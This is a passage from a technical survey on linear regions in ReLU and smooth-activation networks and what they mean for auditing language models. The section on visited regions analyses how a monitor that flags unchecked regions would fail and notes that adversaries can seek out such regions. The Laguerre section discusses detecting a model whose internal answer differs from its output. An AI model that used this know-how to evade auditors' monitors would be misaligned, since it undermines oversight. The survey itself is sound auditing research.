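Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured how crowded the borders between regions are near individual inputs. They chose several perpendicular directions around an input and took the two points at distance r from it along each direction, which form the corners of a small solid. They ran the corners through the network and counted the neurons that were on at some corners and off at others.

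For f at (0.2, 0.3) with r = 0.25 and the two axes as directions, the corners are (0.45, 0.3), (−0.05, 0.3), (0.2, 0.55) and (0.2, 0.05). Only the neuron for x changes state among them, so the count is 1. In the first layer, this method is exact, because a flat border crosses the solid only if it separates some of the corners. In later layers it is approximate, because the earlier layers distort the solid. Humayun and colleagues found that the distortion stayed low when r was small. The solid also covers only the chosen directions (25 in several of their experiments), so the method can miss borders in other directions.

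Humayun and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, for far longer than it needed to fit them. The density of borders near the data fell, rose, and then fell again after about 10,000 training steps. During this second drop, plane slices showed borders collecting around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one digit to another. The network also became much better at classifying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They link these changes to grokking, a sudden improvement on new inputs long after a network has fitted its training data. They saw similar changes in convolutional networks and in small transformers, one of which used GELU instead of ReLU.

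*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also describes regions concentrating near the training samples until the training error reaches zero, then moving away while the network learns to generalise.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reproduces the late fall and gives a formula for the density. The formula adds a little random noise to the biases, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact position of each border. For a single layer, the density at an input x is

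Σ ‖w_i‖ · φ(w_i·x + b_i)

where φ is the bell curve of the noise and the sum covers every neuron that affects the output. A neuron adds a lot when its sum at x is close to zero, which means that its border is nearby. The average of this density over the data gives an upper bound on how much the output varies around the data. This offers one explanation for why a network with few borders near its training data resists small malicious changes.

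These findings fit with Hanin and Rolnick's stable counts, because borders can move without changing in number. In a single layer, the formula fixes the total, so movement cannot change it. The movement helps an auditor if the borders move away from ordinary inputs, because each local map then holds for a larger set of similar inputs. But the borders gather where the network changes its decision, so each local map holds for the smallest range of inputs where an auditor most wants to know what the network will do.

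### Activation patterns in a small transformer

Nearly all of these measurements come from networks that classify images or random points. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, instead counted patterns in the MLP layers of a very small transformer with two blocks and 104,448 parameters. The model takes strings made from three types of bracket and outputs how deeply the brackets are nested and whether they match. Each MLP layer has 64 inputs, 256 ReLU neurons and no biases.

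McCann ran 220,738 samples through the model. In the first MLP layer, they produced 67,313 different activation patterns, an average of 3.3 samples per pattern. In the second, they produced 145,834, an average of 1.5 samples per pattern.

To compare this with the number of possible regions, we need a different formula, because without biases all the borders pass through the origin. Take a flat slice parallel to one neuron's border, on the side where that neuron is on. It meets every region on that side, and the other n − 1 borders cut it into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. The other side is a mirror image, so the total is

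2·R(n − 1, d − 1)

For f with its third bias changed to zero, this gives 2·R(2, 1) = 6, as before. For 256 neurons and 64 inputs, it gives about 2^203. The model also rescales each vector before the MLP layer, but this doesn't lower the number, because rescaling a vector never changes its activation pattern in a layer without biases. The samples therefore reached about one region in 2^187 in the first layer and one in 2^186 in the second.

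Most of the other regions can't be reached by any valid input. There are about 2^160 bracket strings of 62 symbols, the maximum length in training. Even if every position in every string up to that length gave the layer a different vector, the layer would receive fewer than 2^167 vectors, and it has 2^203 regions. This count proves that almost every region is irrelevant to the task, though it doesn't identify the relevant ones. The same kind of count didn't rule out any regions in OPT-125M.

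The task doesn't seem to require so many patterns. A hand-written version of the algorithm used 15 MLP neurons, which allow at most 32,768 patterns, while the trained model uses all 256 neurons in both layers. McCann concludes that the layers divide up their inputs in a distributed way, without a separate role for each neuron.

Few such counts seem to have been published for larger ReLU language models. A layer of OPT-125M has twelve times as many neurons as McCann's, and ordinary text is far more varied than strings of brackets, so almost every token would probably have its own activation pattern, though this extrapolates from one toy model.

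### What an auditor can conclude from visited regions

An auditor who has collected 145,834 patterns can use a linear program to check a property throughout each pattern's region, within a chosen size limit. Each sample then also covers inputs that nobody has tried. A computer can check all of these regions, although no person could read that many local maps.

The auditor could then deploy the model with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever an input falls outside the checked regions. Judging by McCann's numbers, this would probably work badly. Suppose k of the patterns in the second layer appeared exactly once. The others appeared at least twice, so k + 2·(145,834 − k) is at most 220,738, which means that k is at least 70,930. At least 32% of the samples were therefore alone in their region. By the Good–Turing estimate, roughly a third or more of new samples from the same source would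 land in regions that the auditor hadn't checked and trigger an alarm. The same calculation gives no useful lower bound for the first layer. Barua and colleagues found a similar problem directly in their largest spam classifier, where almost half of the regions that test emails visited were new.

Sampling supports a weaker, statistical guarantee. If a property holds for all 220,738 samples, and they are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than about one in 74,000 inputs from the same source. This bound follows from the number of samples alone and requires no knowledge of regions, but it doesn't cover inputs from a different source. Someone who wants the model to misbehave can search for an input in an unchecked region, and in McCann's second layer even ordinary bracket strings often reach such regions.

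## Grouping regions into pieces a person can read

Even McCann's small transformer uses far too many regions for a person to read, so several research teams merge regions into larger pieces. These pieces are easier to read, but many no longer describe exactly what the layer computes. The merging methods also need control experiments, because a method that finds sensible pieces in a trained network might find equally sensible ones in a random network.

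### Reusing one local map with a known error

The simplest way to merge regions is to use the local map from one input for everything nearby. For a single layer, we already have a formula for the error: each neuron that has switched adds its column of W2 times the absolute value of its sum. If the input moves by at most r, the sum of neuron i changes by at most r·‖w_i‖. The neuron can switch only if this is larger than |s_i|, where s_i is its sum at the starting input, and its sum then ends up at most r·‖w_i‖ − |s_i| past zero. If c_i is the neuron's column of W2, the total error is at most

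Σ ‖c_i‖ · max(0, r·‖w_i‖ − |s_i|)

At (−1, 3), the local map of f is 1 − x. Within a distance of 1 from this point, only the neuron for x + y − 1 can switch, so the error from using 1 − x is at most √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The error reaches this limit at about (−1.71, 2.29). The formula 1 − x therefore approximates f across the whole disc, which covers parts of two regions, with a known worst-case error.

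In a layer with thousands of neurons, a small change in the input could switch many of them, and the bound adds their errors as if they were all in the same direction. The bound would probably become too loose to be useful long before the piece was large enough to have a recognisable meaning.

### Active paths

A different way of merging regions keeps the description exact. For each neuron, we group all the inputs that turn it on, regardless of the other neurons' states. In f, the neuron for x is on in four of the seven regions, the neuron for y in four, and the neuron for x + y − 1 in three. This replaces the seven separate regions with three overlapping half-planes, each with a single formula. The value of f at any input is the sum of the formulas whose half-planes contain that input.

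*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) extends this idea to several layers. A path consists of one neuron from each hidden layer, and is active for an input if all its neurons are on. An active path contributes the input multiplied by all the weights along the path, and the network's output is exactly the sum of these contributions. (Adding an always-on neuron to each layer accounts for biases.) The inputs that activate a path form a union of linear regions.

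There are far fewer paths than activation patterns. Two hidden layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 paths and 2^512 conceivable patterns. But if half the neurons in each layer are on, 16,384 paths are active at once, and a reader would have to add them all up to explain one output. In a single MLP layer, a path is one neuron, so the method reproduces the neuron-by-neuron description that was already hard to read.

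A path's region can also consist of separate parts. The folding network from the section on bounds computes u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). Suppose we add a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(0.5 − u). The path through the ReLU(x) neuron and this new neuron is active when x is between 0 and 0.5 and when x is above 1.5.

To avoid this, Yadav and colleagues designed a network in which a separate stack of purely linear maps decides which neurons are on. Each path's region is then an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden layer, so it is always convex. On the CIFAR10 photographs, a small network of this kind reached a test accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 72.2% for a ReLU network and 40.8% for a purely linear one. In a larger architecture, it did slightly worse than ReLU. A control version with its on/off boundaries frozen at random positions took much longer to fit a simple curve,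 so it matters that training can move the boundaries. But like the bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues, this design is for new models and doesn't simplify an already trained ReLU layer.

### The case against directions alone

Many interpretability researchers use directions in activation space as their basic unit of analysis. On this view, each concept has a direction, and a vector that extends further in that direction represents the concept more strongly. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that directions alone cannot describe how a network uses its nonlinearities.

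Doubling a vector doubles the output of a linear network without biases, but in a ReLU network it can switch neurons. For example, f is 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4), but at (0.8, 0.8) it is 1 rather than 1.6, because the third neuron has switched on. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in one hidden layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the predicted class changed, in one case from cougar to cheetah, even though the direction in that layer stayed the same. They note that the new class is often related to the old one, which suggests that directions carry meaning, but only over some range of sizes that can't be determined from the directions alone.

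Their second argument concerns superposition, in which features share neurons and interfere with one another. ReLU can remove interference too weak to turn a neuron on, but each combination of features interferes differently. So even with a complete list of feature directions, a researcher would usually have to calculate the interference to find out which neurons are on.

Black and colleagues therefore propose describing networks using groups of linear regions, which they call polytopes, rather than reading the regions one at a time. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so their local maps are usually similar, and a group of nearby regions with similar maps could serve as a feature.

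### Clusters of activation patterns

To test whether such groups have meanings, Black and colleagues ran text through GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and recorded the sums its MLP layers compute before applying the nonlinearity. They grouped the resulting vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as strings of DNA or a particular emotional state.

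Black and colleagues then discarded the sizes of the sums and kept only their signs, which give an activation pattern. They measured the distance between two patterns by counting the neurons whose states differ (the Hamming distance). Many of the clusters still made sense. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. They found this mildly surprising, but a pattern keeps much of the information about size because its inequalities confine the input to a small region.

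In a ReLU layer, a cluster of patterns would be a union of exact regions, and a program could look up the exact affine map for each region. But the label "strings of DNA" describes what the inputs have in common, not what the layer does to them. The cluster also contains only patterns that appeared in the sample. In GPT-2, inputs with the same pattern don't even share an affine map, because its GELU neurons have no exact on and off states.

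In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that every ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, even one with random weights, so finding polytopes in a trained network is not evidence that they are the right unit for understanding it. The reader also pointed out that similar inputs should have similar activations under almost any theory of how networks work, so readable clusters are not specific evidence for polytopes.

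A short calculation supports this objection. Suppose a layer has no biases and its random weights favour no direction. The border of a neuron separates two inputs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. With 256 neurons, the patterns of two inputs 30 degrees apart differ in about 43 neurons on average, while those of two inputs at right angles differ in 128. Similar inputs therefore get similar patterns even in an untrained layer, and clustering the patterns would recover groups that already existed in the inputs. A proper control would feed the same vectors to a layer with random weights and check whether its clusters are less readable than the trained layer's. Black and colleagues used an untrained network as a control, but in an experiment on the density of borders.

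For a more direct test of directions, Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks data into additive parts, to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small. They then compared these with the clusters of patterns. Most of the directions appeared to have a single meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1. If meanings depended strongly on the region, even good directions might have had several unrelated meanings. The researchers conclude that some feature directions stay coherent across all the polytopes in a layer. This weakens the argument for replacing directions.

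### Where the borders are dense

The density experiment tested whether training places more borders between inputs with different meanings. For any two activations, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between their patterns by the ordinary distance between the activations. For f, the inputs (−1, 3) and (2, −0.5) differ in two neurons and are about 4.6 apart, so the density between them is about 0.43. Dividing by distance matters because points farther apart would have more borders between them even if the borders were spread evenly.

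In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. An untrained network did not show this difference, so training produced it. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output, where activations carry more information about the class, but it was still small. The p-value of about 10^−46 makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure whether the effect is large enough to use. An auditor could not use an average difference this small to divide the space into meaningful pieces.

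Black and colleagues' prediction about scaling did less well. They expected that as they scaled an activation up or down, the predicted class would change where the activation crossed many borders. But the borders were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin. This peak appeared even along random directions, though not in untrained networks. When they scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few borders.

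For a single layer, borders become rare far from the origin because each neuron switches at most once along any ray t·v. The neuron's sum on that ray is t·(w·v) + b, which is zero for at most one value of t. After the last neuron has switched, the output can still change, and so can the predicted class if one class's score grows faster than another's.

*On polytopes* gives a reason to expect weak results of this kind. Suppose someone draws a sine curve by choosing random points on it and joining them with straight lines. The length of any single line mostly reflects the random choice of points. Only averages over many lines carry information about the curve, because a good drawing needs more points where the curve bends sharply. The critique argues that the regions of a neural network are similar: the shape of one region is mostly noise, while the density of many regions is a rough measure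 of curvature. On this reading, Humayun and colleagues found borders gathering at the edges between classes because that is where the function bends most. (The same critique dismisses applications of tropical geometry to machine learning, and a commenter on *On polytopes* called that deeply overconfident.)

The critique is a strong argument against looking for meaning in single regions. But even if it is right, an auditor can't ignore them, because a border in an accidental position still affects the output, and a guarantee has to hold for the network as it is.

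Another objection in the discussion was that transformers rescale the vector before each MLP layer. If a concept's meaning depended on the vector's length, rescaling could move the vector into the wrong region, so training should favour meanings that depend only on direction. One of the authors found this plausible but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. In a layer without biases, like McCann's, each region is a set of directions. Rescaling also solves only part of the original problem. It cancels the effect of doubling the whole vector, but doubling one feature among several still changes the direction of the sum and can switch neurons on or off.

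Black and colleagues' main doubt is how to split the clusters into individual features. Each input belongs to one cluster, so a photograph of a duck on a sunny day might be in a "duck on a sunny day" cluster, with no separate pieces for "duck" and "sunny". They suggest looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, which would let several features be present at once, but they are unsure whether the benefits of polytopes outweigh the drawbacks.

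### Hidden experts

The mixtures of experts in Boix-Adsera's experiments (see the first section) suggest another kind of piece. A router scores each small MLP, or expert, for the current input and runs only the highest-scoring ones. Boix-Adsera hypothesises that ordinary MLP layers in trained transformers are close to such mixtures. If so, each input would need only a small part of the layer, and a person could study the parts separately.

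The hypothesis comes from the observation that activations seem to be sparse in a dictionary, meaning that each vector is roughly a combination of a few directions from a long fixed list. Boix-Adsera proves that if every input is a combination of k such directions, and the directions are nearly perpendicular, then a mixture that runs k one-neuron experts can approximate any linear function. For example, if each input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, a mixture can copy the input to the output with one active neuron, while an ordinary MLP needs d.

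Gaussian data, which are spread out in every direction, have no such structure. Boix-Adsera proves that a mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons can't copy these data well unless the number of possible combinations of experts grows exponentially with d.

To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera recorded about four million input vectors for the middle MLP layer in each of three small language models and trained mixtures to reproduce the layer's outputs. Each mixture had 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts, plus a small ordinary MLP that was always active. In two of the models, Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, some mixtures matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active neurons. In the third, Pythia-70M, a mixture with 256 active neurons left about 2.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

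The mixtures do not keep the exact link to the original layer, because their experts and router were trained rather than derived from the layer's weights. The 2.3% is also only an average over encyclopedia text. The pieces are less manageable than "a few experts per input" suggests. The inputs that activate the same experts form a flat-sided region of the router, but there are about 10^167 ways to choose 64 experts from 10,000. A person would so have to study the experts one by one, and there are more experts than the original layer had neurons.

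The mixtures lost nearly all their advantage on random vectors, which shows that the inputs matter but not whether the layer itself has any hidden structure. The theorem for sparse inputs applies to every linear function, even a meaningless one, so a layer with random weights might also be easy to imitate on real text. Someone could test this by training mixtures to imitate a randomly weighted MLP on the same real vectors. If they did equally well, the expert structure would come from the inputs rather than from what the layer had learned.

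### Regions fitted to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, skip the layer's weights entirely and look for regions where activations gather. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that covers the data with many overlapping Gaussian clouds. An activation x that belongs to cloud k has the form

x = μ_k + L_k·z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of the cloud, the columns of L_k are the main directions in which the cloud spreads, and z gives the position along those directions. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per cloud and fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds to 100 million residual-stream vectors from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, open models from Meta and Google.

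Many clouds are easy to describe. A broad one in Llama covers film and fiction genres, and its internal directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories. A narrow one covers the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, government committees and historic registers. Gemma's clouds are more often narrow and tied to particular words, while most of Llama's cover broad topics even with 32,000 clouds. Some concepts span several clouds. Among 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three.

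These regions have no exact link to what an MLP layer computes. They describe where activations are, and the same clouds would fit equally well if someone replaced every weight in the next MLP layer. A ReLU layer's linear regions have flat borders, but the points that are equally likely under two clouds usually form a curved surface, because the clouds can spread in different directions.

A cloud has only ten main directions, but that is still too many for an exact analysis that uses the cloud as its set of inputs. If someone fitted such a cloud to the rescaled inputs of an OPT-125M layer, which has 3,072 neurons, the flat ten-dimensional slice through the cloud could meet up to about 2 × 10^28 linear regions. The noise term also moves real inputs off the slice.

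Shafran and colleagues compared their clouds with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They calculated the share of each reconstruction, weighted by the length of its parts, that came from parts interpretable in context. This share averaged 0.96 for the clouds and 0.29 for the autoencoders. The comparison isn't quite even, because the tests for interpretability differed. An autoencoder's feature counted as interpretable if an existing description of it fitted the text. For a position inside a cloud, human judges checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points in the cloud lacked.

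The causal tests are stronger evidence, because they change the activations and measure the effect on the model. One benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, such as which continent a city is in. The researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The table shows accuracy in per cent. DAS is a supervised method that uses labelled examples to learn where each piece of information is.

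| Model | Information | Sparse autoencoder | Factor analyzers | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
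| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Position of the right answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The factor analyzers beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks, and DAS on two. Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures for this test to the benchmark's own training data, which may have helped. When they repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres of the clouds, accuracy on continents, languages and countries barely changed, but accuracy on the position of the right answer fell from 80% to 39%. So the choice of cloud seems to be enough for broad facts about a place, while finer information depends on position within a cloud.

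The second causal test was steering, or changing activations to push the model's text towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues moved the last activation of the prompt "I think that" part of the way towards a cloud's centre, and another language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although one of the two layers lowered the average. Mentioning the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

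These results show that the clouds correspond to something the model uses. The clouds are a good source of hypotheses for an auditor, such as "this region represents emotions", but they can't show that a layer behaves a certain way throughout a region.

### Labelling regions by the token they lead to

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start with the output layer, where each region already has a token as its label. A language model's output layer gives each token j a score U_j·h + b_j, where h is the final vector and U_j is the token's weight vector. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. The vectors that give the same top prediction form a convex cell with flat sides, and together the cells form a power diagram (also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram), with U_j/2 as the centre of token j's cell. This is exact even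 in a model with GELU or SwiGLU layers, because the output layer is affine.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells. For example, "pet" is the union of the cells for "dog", "cat" and so on. A model with 50,000 tokens has at most 50,000 cells, far fewer than the roughly 10^748 linear regions of one OPT-125M layer.

Ma and Wolfinger extend the cells to earlier layers with a method they call the Geometric Lens. They take a token's vector at some layer, run the rest of the model with attention to all other tokens cut off, and give the vector the label of the cell where it ends up. Because each token attends only to itself, attention becomes a fixed linear map. In a model with ReLU layers, the remaining computation is then piecewise linear, apart from the rescaling steps, which their theorem leaves out.

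The resulting pieces are exact only for a model that stops attending to other tokens at that layer, and their labels show which token that model would predict. The real model continues to attend to the other tokens. A linear region can also have more than one label. For example, the decision boundary of the classifier built from f ran through the triangular region. We would have to divide regions further wherever the predicted token changes.

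Ma and Wolfinger argue that when a model uses smooth activation functions, some ReLU network matches it as closely as we like on a given dataset. This guarantees that suitable regions exist but doesn't construct them, and it covers only the inputs in that dataset. The lens avoids the problem because it runs the original model without writing out the regions.

They tested the cells with lists of words for animals, plants, events and mental activities. First, they trained linear classifiers to separate two lists using numbers derived from the cells. For animals and plants in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the error rate was 11.1%, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier definitions of a concept. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier definitions did better than cells, with 8.7% against 10.8%. The differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs, so cells weren't clearly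 better than the other definitions in this test. When they shuffled the words between the two lists, the error rate rose to about 50% for every method. This control is essential because a linear classifier with enough dimensions can separate almost any two short lists, and the result shows that the categories are real.

The second test looked for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog", using a score calculated from the centres and weights of two tokens' cells. A positive score means that the first token beats the second at the centre assigned to the second token's cell. Ma and Wolfinger interpret it as one cell containing the other, which can't be right because the cells of a power diagram don't overlap. The score still identified many true hierarchies. In Phi-2, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, against random baselines of around 51%. In Pythia-70M, accuracy ranged from 92% for animals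 to 45% for mental activities, which was below the random baseline.

The most relevant test for an audit looks for answers that can be read from a model's intermediate vectors but don't appear in its output. Ma and Wolfinger's Paris prompts describe a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then ask which city the Louvre is in. The swap doesn't affect Paris, but most models named one of the two misleading cities more than 90% of the time. Applying the Geometric Lens at layer 20 recovered the right city much more often. In Phi-2, it did so for 56% of the Paris prompts, 31% of the London prompts and 49% of the Berlin prompts, while the model's final answers were right at most 1% of the time. Across four models and three cities, the lens was at least as accurate as two existing methods for reading intermediate vectors, though its accuracy was only 6% in one case.

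A lens like this could alert an auditor when a model has the right answer internally but gives a different one. The lens would also need testing on prompts where the context should change the answer. For example, if the question were about a landmark in Marseille, the swapped name would be correct, and a lens that reported the original name would raise a false alarm.

The lens also needs a causal test, because the model may not use a label in its later computation even if someone can read that label from a vector. A researcher could move the layer-20 vector from the "Paris" piece into the "London" piece, restore normal attention, and check whether the final answer changes more than it does after a random move of the same size. Ma and Wolfinger leave causal interventions to future work.

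## Handling GELU and SwiGLU layers

The exact region lists, counts and inequalities for ReLU layers all depend on a ReLU neuron having a constant slope on each side of zero. Most current language models use smooth functions instead, so their MLP layers have no linear regions. An auditor can approximate these layers with a known error, or replace them with something easier to analyse.

### Functions that curve everywhere

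GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. SiLU, also called Swish, has the same form but uses a different S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Both functions are close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, so their graphs look like ReLU with a rounded corner.

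A GELU neuron that applies GELU directly to its input x outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1.954 at x = 2. If it were affine between those points, it would output 0.977 at x = 1, but it outputs 0.841. The slope of GELU changes at the rate φ(x)·(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. This rate is zero only at x = ±√2, so the slope isn't constant on any interval, however short.

A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, a gate w·x and a value v·x, and outputs SiLU(w·x)·(v·x). With one input and both weights equal to 1, the output is x²·sigmoid(x), which is 0.73 at x = 1, 3.52 at x = 2 and almost exactly 100 at x = 10. This output grows roughly as x² for large positive x, whereas a GELU neuron is nearly linear far from zero.

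Most open models use GELU or SiLU, the activation function in SwiGLU. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, checked the top 15 text-generation models on Hugging Face and found GELU in seven and SiLU in eight. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use GeGLU, which is SwiGLU with GELU in place of SiLU. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models (2025) instead use squared ReLU, max(0, z)². A squared-ReLU layer has the same flat borders as a ReLU layer, so its activation patterns still define exact regions, but the formula in each region is quadratic instead of affine.

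### Regions with soft borders

One way to keep the idea of regions is to let an input belong to several at once. Balestriero and Baraniuk developed this approach in *From Hard to Soft* (2018), which extends their work on max-affine splines. A ReLU neuron applies the larger of two formulas, 0 and z. Balestriero and Baraniuk instead treat the choice between them as uncertain and use a Gaussian mixture model to calculate the probability of each. The formula z has probability e^z/(1 + e^z), which is sigmoid(z), so the probability-weighted average of the two formulas is z·sigmoid(z), the SiLU function.

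They also add a parameter β between 0 and 1 that controls how sharply the neuron switches between outputting 0 and outputting z. The output becomes z·sigmoid(βz/(1 − β)), which approaches ReLU as β approaches 1, equals SiLU at β = 0.5, and approaches the line z/2 as β approaches 0. GELU fits the same pattern, with Φ(z) as the probability of outputting z, although it doesn't come from this mixture.

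For a whole layer, we can treat the neurons as independently on or off and multiply their probabilities. Suppose we replace ReLU with SiLU in the three-neuron example f. At (−1, 3) the sums are −1, 3 and 1, so the neurons are on with probabilities 0.27, 0.95 and 0.73. The ReLU layer's pattern, 0 1 1, gets a weight of 51%, and 0 0 1, which can't occur in the ReLU layer, gets 2.5%. Averaging the local maps of all eight patterns with these weights gives 1.86, which is exactly the SiLU layer's output. The original f gives 2 at this point.

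The soft description is exact, but it doesn't shorten anything. Every conceivable pattern contributes at every input, so an auditor can no longer discard the impossible ones. The probabilities are still a useful diagnostic, because the ReLU description is a good approximation at any input where nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

### Straight pieces with a known error

GELU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.17 below it, with the largest difference near z = ±0.75. For SiLU, the largest difference is 0.28. An auditor can use these bounds to extend a proof about a ReLU layer to a smooth one.

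Let g be f with GELU in place of ReLU. Only the neuron for x + y − 1 has a negative entry in W2, so only that neuron can make g larger than f, and it can add at most 0.17. Since f never exceeds 1 on the unit square, g never exceeds 1.17 there. The true maximum of g on the square is 0.84, so g never exceeds 1 there, but the 1.17 bound is too loose to prove it.

Shorter pieces give a tighter bound. Joining points on the GELU curve 0.2 apart with straight lines gives an error of at most 0.004 per neuron, or 0.012 for all three, which is small enough to prove the claim. Halving the spacing divides the error by four.

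Approximating GELU with straight segments adds borders. Covering sums from −4 to 4 takes 40 segments (outside that range, ReLU matches GELU to within about 0.0001). Each neuron then has 41 parallel borders instead of one, and a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 126,000. The errors also add up. If every column of W2 had length 1, the guaranteed error bound for that layer would be about 12, because it assumes that every neuron is as wrong as possible and that all the errors point the same way. SwiGLU is harder still because multiplying a piecewise-linear gate by the value gives a product of two sums, which the auditor also has to approximate.

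Hu and colleagues tested how coarse such an approximation can be. They wanted to compress models, because a layer with a linear activation function can be reduced to a single matrix. When they replaced GELU with one straight line throughout Falcon-7B, its accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 75% to zero.

TARDIS replaces the activation function with a line only where each neuron's sums usually fall. About 65% of a neuron's sums lay within a fifth of its total range. A small predictor identifies neurons outside their usual range, and the program recomputes those with the original function. TARDIS removed 80% of the MLP parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model but reduced accuracy by 10.9%. Its weakness for an audit is that it fits the lines to minimise average error on sample text, and the predictor can miss a neuron that has left its usual range.

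### Building a layer that is easier to audit

A developer could instead replace the activation function with ReLU and train the model further. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this in *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), mainly to make models faster. They reported that training a model with ReLU from the start has a negligible effect on performance, and that existing Falcon and Llama models switched to ReLU recovered most of their accuracy with further training.

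The converted model would again have exact linear regions, though an enormous number of them. But it is a different model, and similar benchmark scores don't show that it behaves the same way as the original on rare inputs. An audit of the converted model therefore applies to the original only if someone also bounds the difference between them. The simplest solution is to deploy the converted model instead of the original.

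The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues trained go further and remove the regions altogether, since each neuron simply outputs (w·x)·(v·x). If an auditor picks one output direction, the layer's push along it is a quadratic function of the input, xᵀQx, where the matrix Q comes directly from the weights. Its eigenvectors e_k and eigenvalues λ_k turn the function into a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁·(e₁·x)² + λ₂·(e₂·x)² + …

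A neuron that multiplies its two inputs, for instance, computes

x·y = ½·((x + y)/√2)² − ½·((x − y)/√2)²

with eigenvalues ½ and −½. On a circle of radius r, the output therefore lies between −r²/2 and r²/2. The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. In a bilinear layer without biases, the largest push along a direction, over all inputs of length r, is r² times the largest eigenvalue. Transformers usually fix the length of each vector before the MLP layer (apart from a learned rescaling that we can fold into the weights), so one eigenvalue calculation covers every input the layer can receive. For a ReLU layer, a similar guarantee requires a search over on and off states.

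Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of the computation in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that performance stayed competitive. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and noise added during training made the features easier to interpret. Bilinear layers are attractive even if the features turn out to be hard to interpret, because an exact worst-case bound doesn't depend on interpreting the eigenvectors.

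None of this transfers exactly to SwiGLU. When a gate is far above zero, SiLU(w·x) is close to w·x and the neuron is almost bilinear. When the gate is far below zero, the neuron is almost off, and between these two ranges neither approximation holds.

### Freezing the gate

An auditor who only cares about one input can also get an exact matrix from an unmodified GELU or SwiGLU model. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that each smooth activation is a product. For example, SiLU(x) is x times sigmoid(x), so we can calculate sigmoid(x) at the chosen input, treat it as a constant, and keep x as the variable.

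At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731·x, which gives exactly the right output there. But SiLU's slope at that point is 0.928, because the sigmoid also increases with x. The table compares the frozen map with the tangent line, which has the correct slope.

| x | SiLU(x) | Frozen map | Tangent line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
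| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |

When the input moves from 1 to 1.1, the frozen map is off by 0.021 and the tangent line by less than 0.002. However, the tangent line needs a constant term, because its slope times the input (0.928 × 1) doesn't equal the output (0.731). In a ReLU neuron without a bias, the frozen gate and the slope are the same number, so the frozen map is also the tangent line and needs no constant term.

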